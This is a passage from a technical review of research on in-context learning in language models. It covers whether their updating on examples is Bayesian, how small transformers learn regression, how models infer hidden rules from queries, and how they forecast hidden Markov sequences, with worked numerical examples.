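| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% |

An experimenter who stopped at nine examples would conclude that the model in the last column could not learn the new rule. A stronger prior makes this mistake easier to make. If b were −12, the model would switch at 12 examples with an α of 0, but at 144 with an α of 0.5.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave models up to 128 questions with answers that all suited one persona, then asked whether a given statement was something they would say. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state to push it towards or away from a concept. In the formula, steering changes the prior term. Across five persona domains, the formula's predictions on held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was also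 0.98 for the 70-billion-weight version, which switched after only a few examples.

For flipped sentiment labels, which the model was slower to adopt, the correlation was 0.96. The formula did less well on traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science or music, with a correlation of 0.87.

The formula is an impressively compact description, since four fitted numbers reproduce 725 measured averages for each persona. To test it, the researchers held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, which already covered every prompt length from 0 to 128 examples. The correlations therefore don't show whether the formula could predict behaviour after 500 examples from behaviour after 50. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get when many of the measurements are close to 0 or 1, because any curve that rises in about the right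 place will produce one.

Each measurement was also an average over 100 prompts. If a model switched abruptly on every prompt, but at a different point each time, the average would still be a smooth S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. The correlations therefore probably overstate how accurately the formula can predict when a particular predictor, reading a particular set of files, will change its forecast.

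### Coin flips

Coin flips allow a stricter test, because anyone can calculate the ideal forecast. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that all the small open models they tried favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing flips worked much better. Three flips improved Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts considerably, though even after 100 the forecasts did not fully match the true bias.

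Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update much as a Bayesian would and go wrong mainly because of poor priors, but their own figures cast doubt on the claim about updating. In one experiment, a coin came up heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' forecasts, so the researchers added a discount that shrinks the weight of all earlier flips with each new flip. They call the discount slight, but for most of the models it was severe. The best fit for Llama 3.1 8B multiplied the old weights by 0.88 at each flip, which amounts to a memory of about eight flips. For the instruction-trained version, the factor was 0.47, or a memory of about two flips.

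A memory of two flips is far too short for a coin whose bias changes once in a hundred flips. With a discount this strong, the "Bayesian" forecast is almost the same as a running average of recent flips, so predictions that fit one well will also fit the other. Gupta and colleagues ask only whether the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, and say they are not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

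Larger models make a different error. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 coin flips one at a time and asked for a prediction after each. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly but frequently gave forecasts much closer to 0 or 1 than the Bayesian answer. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as updating too much, but another possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to predict the next flip. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best single guess is heads every time, and a model trained to give the best answer may put nearly all its probability there while still having a reasonable estimate of the bias.

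### A condition that Bayesian learners must meet

A researcher can also test for Bayesian learning without knowing a model's prior, by checking whether its forecasts are consistent with one another. If people expect tomorrow's evidence to make them, on average, more confident of something, they should already be more confident of it. *Martingale Score* (2025) states formally that the average of one's possible later beliefs must equal one's present belief, a condition called the martingale property.

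If a coin has landed heads in three of four flips, the ideal forecast of heads on the next flip is 4/6, or two thirds. Another head would raise the forecast to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7), which is again two thirds. The next flip will therefore change the forecast, but the expected change is zero.

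*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests this by having models invent data. In its example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model makes up the other 50, one after another, and repeats this many times. The invented patients contain no information that the model lacked at the start, so its average forecast for patient 100 should equal its forecast for patient 51. If the average drifts, the model is learning from data it made up.

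With 50 real coin flips in the prompt, most models passed when generating 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. When the data were numbers scattered around an average of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both models tested on a version with patients, symptoms and a disease also failed. Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks as it should when real data accumulate, and found that it shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

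This rules out exact Bayesian inference in those models, at least the kind that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. The long runs are the weakest part of the evidence. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, small errors compound here too, so a model that had learned the right thing from the real data could still fail because it is bad at continuing a long sequence. They relied mainly on short runs for this reason, and the models failed some of those too.

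The requirement about order also matters, because a learner who thinks the coin may change can forecast the hundredth flip differently from the next one without contradiction. Documents have a natural order, so it may be reasonable for the forecasts of a model trained on them to depend on order. Even in the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. But when a user knows that the order carries no information, as with a stack of loan files, forecasts that depend on it are unreliable whatever the reason.

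Small violations of Bayesian prediction might not matter much in practice. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that a model's forecasts are not exactly Bayesian, because they depend on the order of the examples, but argues that they can still stay close to Bayesian forecasts. If so, how close they stay has to be measured for each task.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the context. On average, its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the shift. This reverses the pattern with coins, where short runs were fine and long ones drifted, but the tasks have little in common. Kim and colleagues gave the model no data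 to learn from, only its own previous answers, and it may have settled simply by repeating them in the same proportions.

Passing the test is weak evidence of learning, because a predictor that always answers "50%" also passes. Kim and colleagues likewise found that more consistent forecasts did not always better match how often the answers were right.

### From a good fit to a mechanism

The belief-dynamics formula fits well, but so might other formulas. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a similar curve from Bayes' theorem and applied it to GPT-2 models of several sizes. The curve was about as accurate as existing ones, with the advantage that its terms have meanings, such as the prior probability of a task. This makes the formula more useful, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model corresponds to those terms.

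Bigelow and colleagues also did not test the kinds of evidence that would best separate a Bayesian learner from a simpler one. Every example in a prompt supported the same concept, so the amount of evidence always rose with the number of examples. A model that increasingly favoured whatever answers it had seen most often could produce the same S-shaped curve. Prompts that included contrary examples would be more informative, as would prompts that included examples fitting both concepts, which should have no effect on a Bayesian learner.

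In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism more directly by looking at what happens after two forecasts agree. One head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a forecast of 50%. Another head should raise the first forecast to 60% but the second only to 51%, because the second is based on more flips. A single forecast therefore can't show how firmly a learner holds it.

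The researchers gave models either a written-out record of 64 coin flips or a summary stating how many were heads. A Bayesian would treat these as the same evidence. They then picked cases in which the two versions led to nearly the same estimate and added the same 16 new flips to both. In five of the six models tested this way, the estimates moved apart. With four of the models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. With Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

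When the 64 flips were written out, they influenced nine open models as much as 20 to 53 flips should have, depending on the model. When the flips were summarised, the range was 9 to 151. Models with up to 397 billion weights came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. Li and colleagues propose that a model works out a new estimate from the text each time it answers, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence, and that the layout of the text affects how much the old evidence counts.

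Written reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. The 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67 flips, whether they were given as a summary or a full record. The answers followed the written total even when the model had miscounted. The calculation was close to Bayesian, but the models did it in their text. Among the newest commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the equivalent record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both at close to 64 flips. One of those two used a reasoning step that the researchers could not turn off.

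Li and colleagues also qualify the idea that steering acts like a change of prior. They added a steering vector to two 8-billion-parameter models once, at the end of a record, whereas Bigelow and colleagues had applied it throughout. This changed the forecast as intended, but after 16 new flips at most 12% of the change remained in one model and 24% in the other. When real flips had produced the change, more than 40% remained. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered change in place, so the new flips had undone it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered change lasted about as well as one produced by real flips.

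*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) also looks for the mechanism behind the resemblance to Bayesian inference, using small transformers. Their tasks have an enormous number of possible hypotheses but an exact Bayesian solution, so researchers can compare every forecast with the right one. This is a good way to find out what the architecture can compute, but it can't settle what a general-purpose model does with a stack of loan files, because that model's training wasn't built around tasks with exact Bayesian solutions.

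### Choosing a rule and forming one

Even if a model weighed concepts exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, it might only be choosing among concepts it already had. Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviours that a capable model could follow accurately and that they expected it to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The flipped labels were less familiar, but there are only six ways to match three labels to three meanings, so a model that can already use the labels and swap them has every candidate it needs.

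The failure of Xie and colleagues' networks on unseen concepts is only limited evidence that other language models would fail in the same way, because the networks were tiny and were trained on only five concepts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle a new concept by recombining parts of old ones, such as a familiar meaning with an unfamiliar arrangement of words. A model trained on a large share of the world's text has far more parts to recombine.

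In the loan officer example, the belief-dynamics formula could estimate how many files a predictor needs before it favours "ten years at one address" over "good income and few debts". The formula assumes that the address rule is already one of the two candidates. It has no term for how a predictor would come up with that rule if length of residence were not already among its possible reasons for lending money.

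## Learning an unfamiliar function from inputs and outputs

To test whether a network can infer a rule it had not already learned, researchers need to know which rules it was trained on. Nobody knows this for a model trained on a large share of the world's text. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers only on mathematical functions, which lets them choose every training rule and calculate the best possible prediction. Others have given ordinary language models functions that are unlikely to appear in any text.

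### Networks trained only on functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear regression, the problem of finding how much each input contributes to an output. Every training prompt had its own hidden rule of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

where the researchers drew the 20 coefficients, w₁ to w₂₀, at random. The prompt listed some inputs with their outputs and then gave a new input, and the network had to predict its output. It never saw any text.

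Without noise, 20 examples are just enough to determine 20 coefficients, so with 20 or more, least squares, the standard statistical method, makes no error. The network's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

The network had evidently learned a method for working out coefficients, rather than recalling a similar rule from training. It had seen 32 million sets of coefficients, but Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2, more than 300 times the network's own error after 40 examples. A network trained on only 10,000 different rules did about as well, although its best match would have left an error of about 0.5, so it had evidently learned a method too.

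The same approach worked for more complicated functions, with a separate network trained for each kind. One network learned to predict the outputs of new decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, from 100 examples. It outperformed standard tree-learning methods, though it had the advantage of training on exactly that kind of tree.

### Which method the networks use

One candidate is gradient descent, which starts from a guess at the coefficients and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the errors. For a rule with one coefficient, y = wx, each step is

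new w = old w + η × the average of (y − old w × x) × x

where the average runs over the examples and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true coefficient is 2, and take a starting guess of 0 with η at 0.2. The first step moves w to 1, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.75. Each step halves the remaining error.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single attention layer can carry out one such step exactly, if it leaves out a normalisation that ordinary transformers apply. With a starting guess of zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

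(η / N) × the sum, over the N examples, of yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

The product xᵢ · x is large when the new input resembles example i. The layer therefore adds up the examples' outputs, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new input. Attention already computes this kind of sum. When the researchers trained such a layer on regression problems, its predictions became almost identical to those of one gradient step. Stacking several layers produced several gradient steps.

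In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues gave a similar proof for transformers with all their usual parts and compared trained networks with a range of textbook methods. Good methods all agree when there are plenty of examples, so the researchers used problems with fewer examples than coefficients. Many rules fit such problems perfectly, and each method chooses among them differently. On noiseless problems with eight coefficients, a 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares and much less closely with other methods, including a single gradient step. Networks of other depths resembled other methods.

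Akyürek and colleagues could also read estimates of the coefficients from the networks' late layers. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the networks represented the rule itself while computing an answer.

### How varied the training must be

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of different rules a network was trained on and compared its predictions with those of two ideal predictors. One was limited to the training rules and weighted them by Bayes' theorem, like the ideal predictor of the loan officer. The other allowed for any coefficients.

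An invented example shows how much these two predictors can differ. Suppose training contained only the rules y = x and y = 3x, and the new rule is y = 2.5x. Each example has an input of 1 and an output of 2.5, and both predictors expect noise with a variance of 0.25, as in the experiment.

| Examples | Forecast for an input of 1, from the training rules only | Forecast allowing any coefficient |
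|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.44 |

The first predictor quickly becomes certain of the wrong rule, and no amount of further evidence will bring it to 2.5.

The real networks learned rules with eight coefficients from up to 16 noisy examples. With up to about 64 training rules, they behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on rules from training and poorly on new ones. With more rules, they moved towards the second, which allows any coefficients. The effect of further training on the same rules reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that range, it made the networks rely more on the training rules, while above it, it brought them closer to the second predictor, even though they were still seeing only a finite list of rules.

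The 10,000 rules that were enough for Garg and colleagues' network fall below this threshold, but the results do not conflict. Networks trained on more than 64 rules already did better on new rules than a predictor limited to the training rules, and the two experiments differed in noise, number of coefficients and amount of training. The threshold also depends on the network, and was about 2,900 rules for a smaller one.

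Raventós and colleagues call the successful networks non-Bayesian because they departed from the best strategy for their training data, which was to consider only rules from the list. A network that behaves as if any coefficients were possible could equally be described as Bayesian, with a broader prior than its training data justified. Either way, the result matters for the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers one of the concepts behind its training text, because if the training is varied enough, the candidate rules can include some that were not in its training data.

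### Why language models are a different case

These results don't show that a general language model can do the same. The small networks were trained on exactly the kind of prompt they were later tested on, whereas Raventós and colleagues point out that ordinary text contains very few lists of examples in that format. The networks also received numbers as quantities, while a language model has to read them as strings of digits. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

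The new rules were also of the same kind as the rules each network had trained on, so a network trained on linear rules had to find new coefficients but never had to work out that the rule was linear. A comparable network for the loan officer would have trained on thousands of officers who each approved people based on a single fact, and would only need to find which fact this officer uses. A language model that reads her files must first consider that she might ignore income altogether.

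### Language models and plain numbers

Language models can nevertheless do regression without any special training. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models 50 examples each as text, with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and asked for the next output as a number only. In one test, only one of the three inputs affected the output. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for least squares. GPT-4's error was 2.26, slightly better than the 2.58 of gradient boosting, a popular machine-learning method. All of these errors are small, since the outputs were typically about 40 away from zero.

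Least squares has an advantage here because it assumes a linear rule. Gradient boosting does not, and the researchers ran it with default settings, so beating it on a linear problem with 50 examples is a modest achievement. The results on unusual curves are more impressive. The researchers invented one curve, a rising line with two waves added, so that it would not be in any model's training data, and eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. The language models did poorly when the hidden function was a neural network with random weights. They may therefore be good at functions that people would write down and much worse at arbitrary ones.

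Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with newer open models, chiefly Qwen-3 with 8 to 32 billion weights. They drew the hidden functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, so they could compare the models' predictions with exact Bayesian ones. With up to 49 examples, the models' errors were generally close to those of the Bayesian predictions. The 14-billion-weight model did better than the smallest model, but the largest did no better than the 14-billion-weight one.

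Akata and colleagues also report that the models easily beat a method that copies the output of the nearest example, which they take as evidence against simple recall. The models' closeness to the Bayesian reference is better evidence, because the copying method is a weak baseline. In the published settings, the functions and the noise both have a variance of 0.001. Copying an output also copies its noise, so the error has a variance of at least 0.002, and always predicting zero would do just as well or better.

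On functions that change quickly, the models had smaller errors than the reference. No predictor can beat exact inference on average when the functions come from the distribution that the inference assumes, so the difference must be due to chance or to a reference that was not quite exact.

### What the names of the columns add

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 20 real datasets from nine fields, among them structural engineering and biomedicine. Six of the datasets were released too late for any of the models to have trained on them. The study measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

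When the prompt named each column of numbers, the models reached a median R² between 0.18 and 0.43 with five examples, while the best conventional methods were close to zero. With 100 examples, the two groups were about level, at 0.87 and 0.85.

The researchers then removed the names and kept the numbers. The language models still improved with every increase in the number of examples, so they were learning from the numbers. But they lost their early lead, and from 25 examples onwards they did worse than TabPFN, which, like Garg and colleagues' network, is a transformer trained on artificial datasets. Including the names raised the median R² by 0.34 with five examples but by only 0.04 with 100.

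Other changes to the names showed what the models took from them. The table gives the improvement over having no names, with five examples.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, but values on a different scale | 0.234 |
| Names shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

The names helped because they told the models what each number measured, and familiar vocabulary alone was no use.

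In a further test, Ma and colleagues took 25 physics formulas and gave two of the inputs the same value in every example, which made it impossible to learn from the numbers which input played which part. The models relied on the inputs' names instead, and swapping the two names reversed the predicted relation. The researchers then replaced some of the examples with ones in which the two inputs had different values and the results contradicted the names. The more examples they replaced, the further the predictions moved towards the new examples. For four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating.

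The model gave up even strong expectations when the evidence contradicted them, which is encouraging for predicting unusual targets. This also means that high accuracy on a realistic task with few examples mostly reflects what the model already knew about the subject.

### Hidden programs, languages and preferences

In regression the predictor only has to produce a number. Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the hidden rule, and used three kinds of target:

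- 100 short programs that take a list of numbers and return a result, such as the third number in the list.
- 46 formal languages, which are rules for building strings of letters. One example is any number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- An equation from economics that ranks baskets of goods.

The equation gives each basket a utility,

U = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + …)^(1/r)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the quantities of each good, the weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to one, and r governs how easily one good can replace another. GPT-4o saw pairs of baskets, learned only which had the higher utility, and had to recover the weights and r. The task is a simplified version of learning a person's preferences from their choices.

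The researchers showed GPT-4o 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 randomly chosen observations. Another version of GPT-4o scored the stated programs and languages out of ten, and the score for the equation depended on how close the estimated numbers were to the true values. For each kind of target, a specialised Bayesian program received the same observations. GPT-4o stopped improving at about ten observations, and the Bayesian programs ended with much better scores.

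The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because each Bayesian program searched a set of rules that was certain to contain the right one, a guarantee GPT-4o lacked. This could explain why GPT-4o needed more evidence, but it cannot easily explain why 90 further observations did not help.

For each kind of target, two people inspected 20 answers that had scored below two out of ten. For programs, 17 of the 20 were overcomplicated. For equations, 16 did not take the data into account. For languages, eight were overcomplicated, 11 did not take the data into account, and one fitted neither description.

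One hidden program returned the third number in the list. GPT-4o answered that the program sorted the list and returned the third smallest number. The first observation rules this out, because the program turned [97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51] into 5, and the third smallest number there is 51. Another observation, [36, 17, 96] with the result 96, fits both rules. GPT-4o had found a rule that fit some of the observations and had not checked it against the rest.

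In one of the equation tasks, the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with r at 0.4. GPT-4o described how to fit the numbers to the data, then gave weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with r at 0.5, and described this as a good fit. But with those values, the formula ranks the second basket higher in the first pair in the prompt, which is the opposite order from the hidden function.

Testing the rule on just one observation GPT-4o already had would have revealed both mistakes. In terms of Bayes' theorem, GPT-4o proposed a hypothesis without checking the likelihood, which is how probable the observations are if the hypothesis is true.

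### Choosing the queries

Geng and colleagues also let GPT-4o collect its own data. It started with ten random observations, then had up to 50 rounds. In each round it could submit an input of its choice, test a guessed input-output pair, or stop. This time, its scores kept rising with more data for all three kinds of target.

The improvement could come from better data or from the process of gathering it. To separate the two, the researchers gave the observations from these sessions to a fresh run of GPT-4o. It did worse than the run that had made the queries. Llama 3.3 70B did little or no better with GPT-4o's data than with random observations, although it improved when it made its own queries. The Bayesian programs did not consistently benefit from GPT-4o's choices either. Studies of people have similarly found that learners get limited benefit from experiments someone else designed.

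The result does not fully establish that choosing the queries helps, because in the active sessions GPT-4o could also stop once every five queries to analyse the data and write down its current hypothesis. In the passive run, it received the observations without these steps. If the staged analysis explains the benefit, a predictor with a fixed set of loan files could get the same benefit by reading a few at a time and testing its current rule against the next batch, though Geng and colleagues did not try this.

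GPT-4o scored higher when it could analyse the data freely than when it made queries without reasoning first. Its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on the hidden programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on languages. Having to write each hypothesis as a Python program lowered its score on the hidden programs to 19.2 but gave the best result on equations.

Querying did not help with a fourth kind of target, a board game whose winning condition was secret. There, GPT-4o had to invent a position, propose a move and predict the result before it learned anything. The researchers suspect this was too much to manage at once.

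*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, most of them newer than GPT-4o, on 96 hidden functions, including circuits, ciphers, algorithms and mechanical systems. A model could make 10 or 20 queries, and then had to predict outputs for inputs it had not tried. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, scoring above 70% on most of the easier functions and about 40% on most of the hard ones.

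Yin and colleagues then had three strong models make all ten queries for a circuit or a cipher before seeing any results. The models did about as well as when they saw each result immediately, so they were apparently not using early results to choose better queries later.

The queries were often poor. One circuit computed XOR, which for two inputs is on when exactly one of them is on. In the version with immediate results, o4-mini first tried the circuit with all eight inputs off, then turned on one input at a time. XOR and ordinary OR give the same output for all these queries, because they differ only when at least two inputs are on. o4-mini turned on two inputs together in only one of its ten queries, and it got none of the test questions right.

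For some functions, a fixed list of queries can work as well as an adaptive one, so equal scores do not always mean that a model chose its queries badly. In this experiment, though, there was plenty of room for improvement. If models gain from making queries even though they choose them badly, much of the gain in Geng and colleagues' earlier study probably came from working through the evidence in stages.

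### Whether reasoning helps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that models that reason at length did worse at inferring rules from examples, although they might be expected to do better because GPT-4o's errors looked like failures to check. The researchers showed eight models short records of play from versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, blackjack and a dice game, and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were standard, and others were invented and kept secret. An invented chess rule, for example, might let a piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

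Most models identified more than 90% of the standard rules. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 55% to 65% of the time, while reasoning models stayed below 25%. The other games showed similar gaps. Jin and colleagues examined the failures of three reasoning models. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that were not quantities, such as card suits, which accounted for 40% to 61% of the failures in each game. Other failures came from generalising too quickly or inventing rules that the record did not support.

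The evidence that reasoning itself caused the gap is weak, because the two groups of models differed in other ways. The study compared DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Two of the other three reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini, were also small. The fourth, OpenAI's o3, was not, but nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how it differs from GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged every answer, including its own.

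Jin and colleagues support their result with a mathematical model in which each reasoning step changes the error as follows:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here α is how relevant the step is and γ is how much it changes the model's belief. The paper argues that the expected squared error first falls and then rises as steps accumulate, so there is an ideal length of reasoning. But if γ is constant and the steps are equally good on average, each step multiplies the expected squared error by one fixed number and adds another. The change at each step is then a fixed positive multiple of the change before it, so the error can only keep falling or keep rising. It can fall and then rise only if later steps are worse than earlier ones or change the belief by a different amount. That may well happen in practice, but the formula doesn't explain why.

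Their last experiment suggests that how a model reasons matters more than whether it reasons. The researchers told the reasoning models to list the relevant objects, propose rules and then check each rule against the record. They also added worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and they limited the length of the answer. In chess and the dice game, accuracy on several invented rules rose by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the other models.

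Yin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing some models both with and without extended reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet did better with it, and reasoning models generally outperformed ordinary ones. Geng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 could keep learning from passive observations, but its scores were not significantly higher than those of models without explicit reasoning. Ma and colleagues found that extended reasoning did not substantially improve the newer models they tested.

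These differences may come from the tasks. A model can work out a cipher through many small deductions that it can write down and check, but it has much less to deduce when estimating a beam's strength from five examples. Reasoning also helped in Li and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, where it let models keep an explicit count.

All the evidence in this comparison on stating hidden rules comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Ma and colleagues tested newer models, but asked them to predict numbers rather than state rules. Nobody seems to have repeated Geng and colleagues' comparison with Bayesian programs using the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models also stop learning after ten observations.

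### Predicting the output and stating the rule

A model can get far in regression without stating a rule. Vacareanu and colleagues usually asked models only for a number. When they looked at some models' explanations of their predictions, the explanation sometimes did not lead to the predicted number, so the method it described was not reliably the one that had produced the answer.

Geng and colleagues scored models separately on stating the rule and on predicting new outputs. For hidden programs, both became harder as the programs grew more complex. For languages and equations, a task that was harder by one measure was not always harder by the other.

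A model can also find the rule but make wrong predictions. In Yin and colleagues' mechanical systems, a model could query the positions of some objects at a given moment, and then had to give their coordinates at other moments. Doubling the number of queries barely improved the results, and the researchers attribute this mainly to poor calculation. A model could identify the path of a thrown ball and write down the right equation, but still get the coordinates wrong. A calculator would help a model only if it had already found the rule.

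Some recent studies report that models' ability to state a rule correlates with their ability to apply it. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026), which used pictures as well as text, models that stated more accurate rules also gave more correct answers. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models on text games with hidden rules and found a correlation of 0.54 between stating the rules well and playing efficiently, compared with 0.85 for people.

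Correlations like these are limited evidence that models use the rules they state. A more capable model will tend to do better at both tasks even if it approaches them separately. Testing whether models use their stated rules requires comparing the results case by case, as in the MIRAGE experiments on short lists. In those experiments, Claude 3.5 often gave the right answer alongside a wrong rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* itself raises the possibility that models succeed by looking up similar examples in the prompt.

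How researchers score a stated rule also affects the result. Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies usually judged a rule by whether it worked on new cases. A loan rule that mentions both the applicant's address and their income could pass this test if the two usually go together. Liu and colleagues instead checked whether each part of the stated rule belonged there, and so found that their models listed nearly every attribute.

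Asking for the rule as a computer program removes one source of disagreement, because a computer can run the program without calculation mistakes. *RevengeBench* (2026) takes this approach, asking 12 recent coding agents to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs. The agents alternate between watching a program play and testing it against opponents they write. They have to recover a strategy for a whole game, in which the right prediction can depend on what happened several moves earlier.

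## Recovering the rule behind a sequence of moves

When a target's next move depends on earlier moves, a language model has to work out which of them matter and how the target responds to them.

Counting the target's moves may not help at all. Suppose Ann and Ben each play 12 rounds of rock, paper, scissors (R, P and S) against a machine that makes the same moves against each of them.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
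|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | R | P | P | S | R | S | P | P | R | S | R | S |
| Ann | P | R | S | S | P | R | R | P | S | R | P | S |
| Ben | S | R | P | P | S | R | S | P | P | R | S | R |

Ann and Ben both play each move four times, but Ann chooses at random, while Ben always copies the machine's previous move. From round 2 onwards, Ben's move matches the machine's previous one 11 times out of 11. Ann's matches it four times, about as often as expected by chance. Each match has a probability of 1 if Ben is copying and 1/3 if he is playing at random, so the 11 matches are 3¹¹, or 177,147, times as likely if he is copying. A predictor that only counted moves would give each move a probability of 1/3 for both players, which is the best possible forecast for Ann but a poor one for Ben.

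Ben follows a Markov rule, which means his next move depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds. That number is the order of the rule. Copying the last move has order one, and "if the opponent has just played two different moves, play the third" has order two. A Markov rule can also involve chance, in which case the recent moves determine the probability of each next move.

In a hidden Markov model, the moves depend on something the observer cannot see. Suppose a player has two moods. She plays rock 80% of the time in a bold mood and 20% in a cautious one, and she keeps her mood from one round to the next with a probability of 90%. The best forecast comes from a running estimate of her mood, which the observer updates in three steps after each move:

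1. Use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each mood.
2. Allow for a change of mood before the next round.
3. Average the forecasts for the two moods, weighted by their probabilities.

If the moods start out equally likely, one rock raises the probability of the bold mood to 80%. The probability that she will be bold in the next round is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, so the probability of another rock is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or 64%. A second rock raises the forecast for the following round to 70%, and any other move lowers it to 46%.

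Older moves gradually become less relevant. The effect of her mood in one round is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with each later round, so about a tenth of it is left after ten rounds. This multiplier is called the mixing rate. If it were 0.5, almost none of the effect would be left after ten rounds, and if it were 0.99, about 90% would.

### Forecasts close to the optimum

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested open Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov models, with 2 to 64 hidden states and mixing rates from 0.5 to 0.99. They generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols from each hidden Markov model and gave the language models only the symbols. They compared the language models' forecasts with those of a method that was given all the true probabilities.

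The language models generally became more accurate as the sequences grew, and in many settings they came close to the reference. They also tended to beat Baum–Welch, the standard method for estimating a hidden Markov model from data, even though the researchers gave Baum–Welch the number of hidden states. The forecasts became reliably good when the process was fairly predictable and mixed fast. When it was very random or mixed slowly, the language models needed very long sequences to reach the reference or did not reach it at all.

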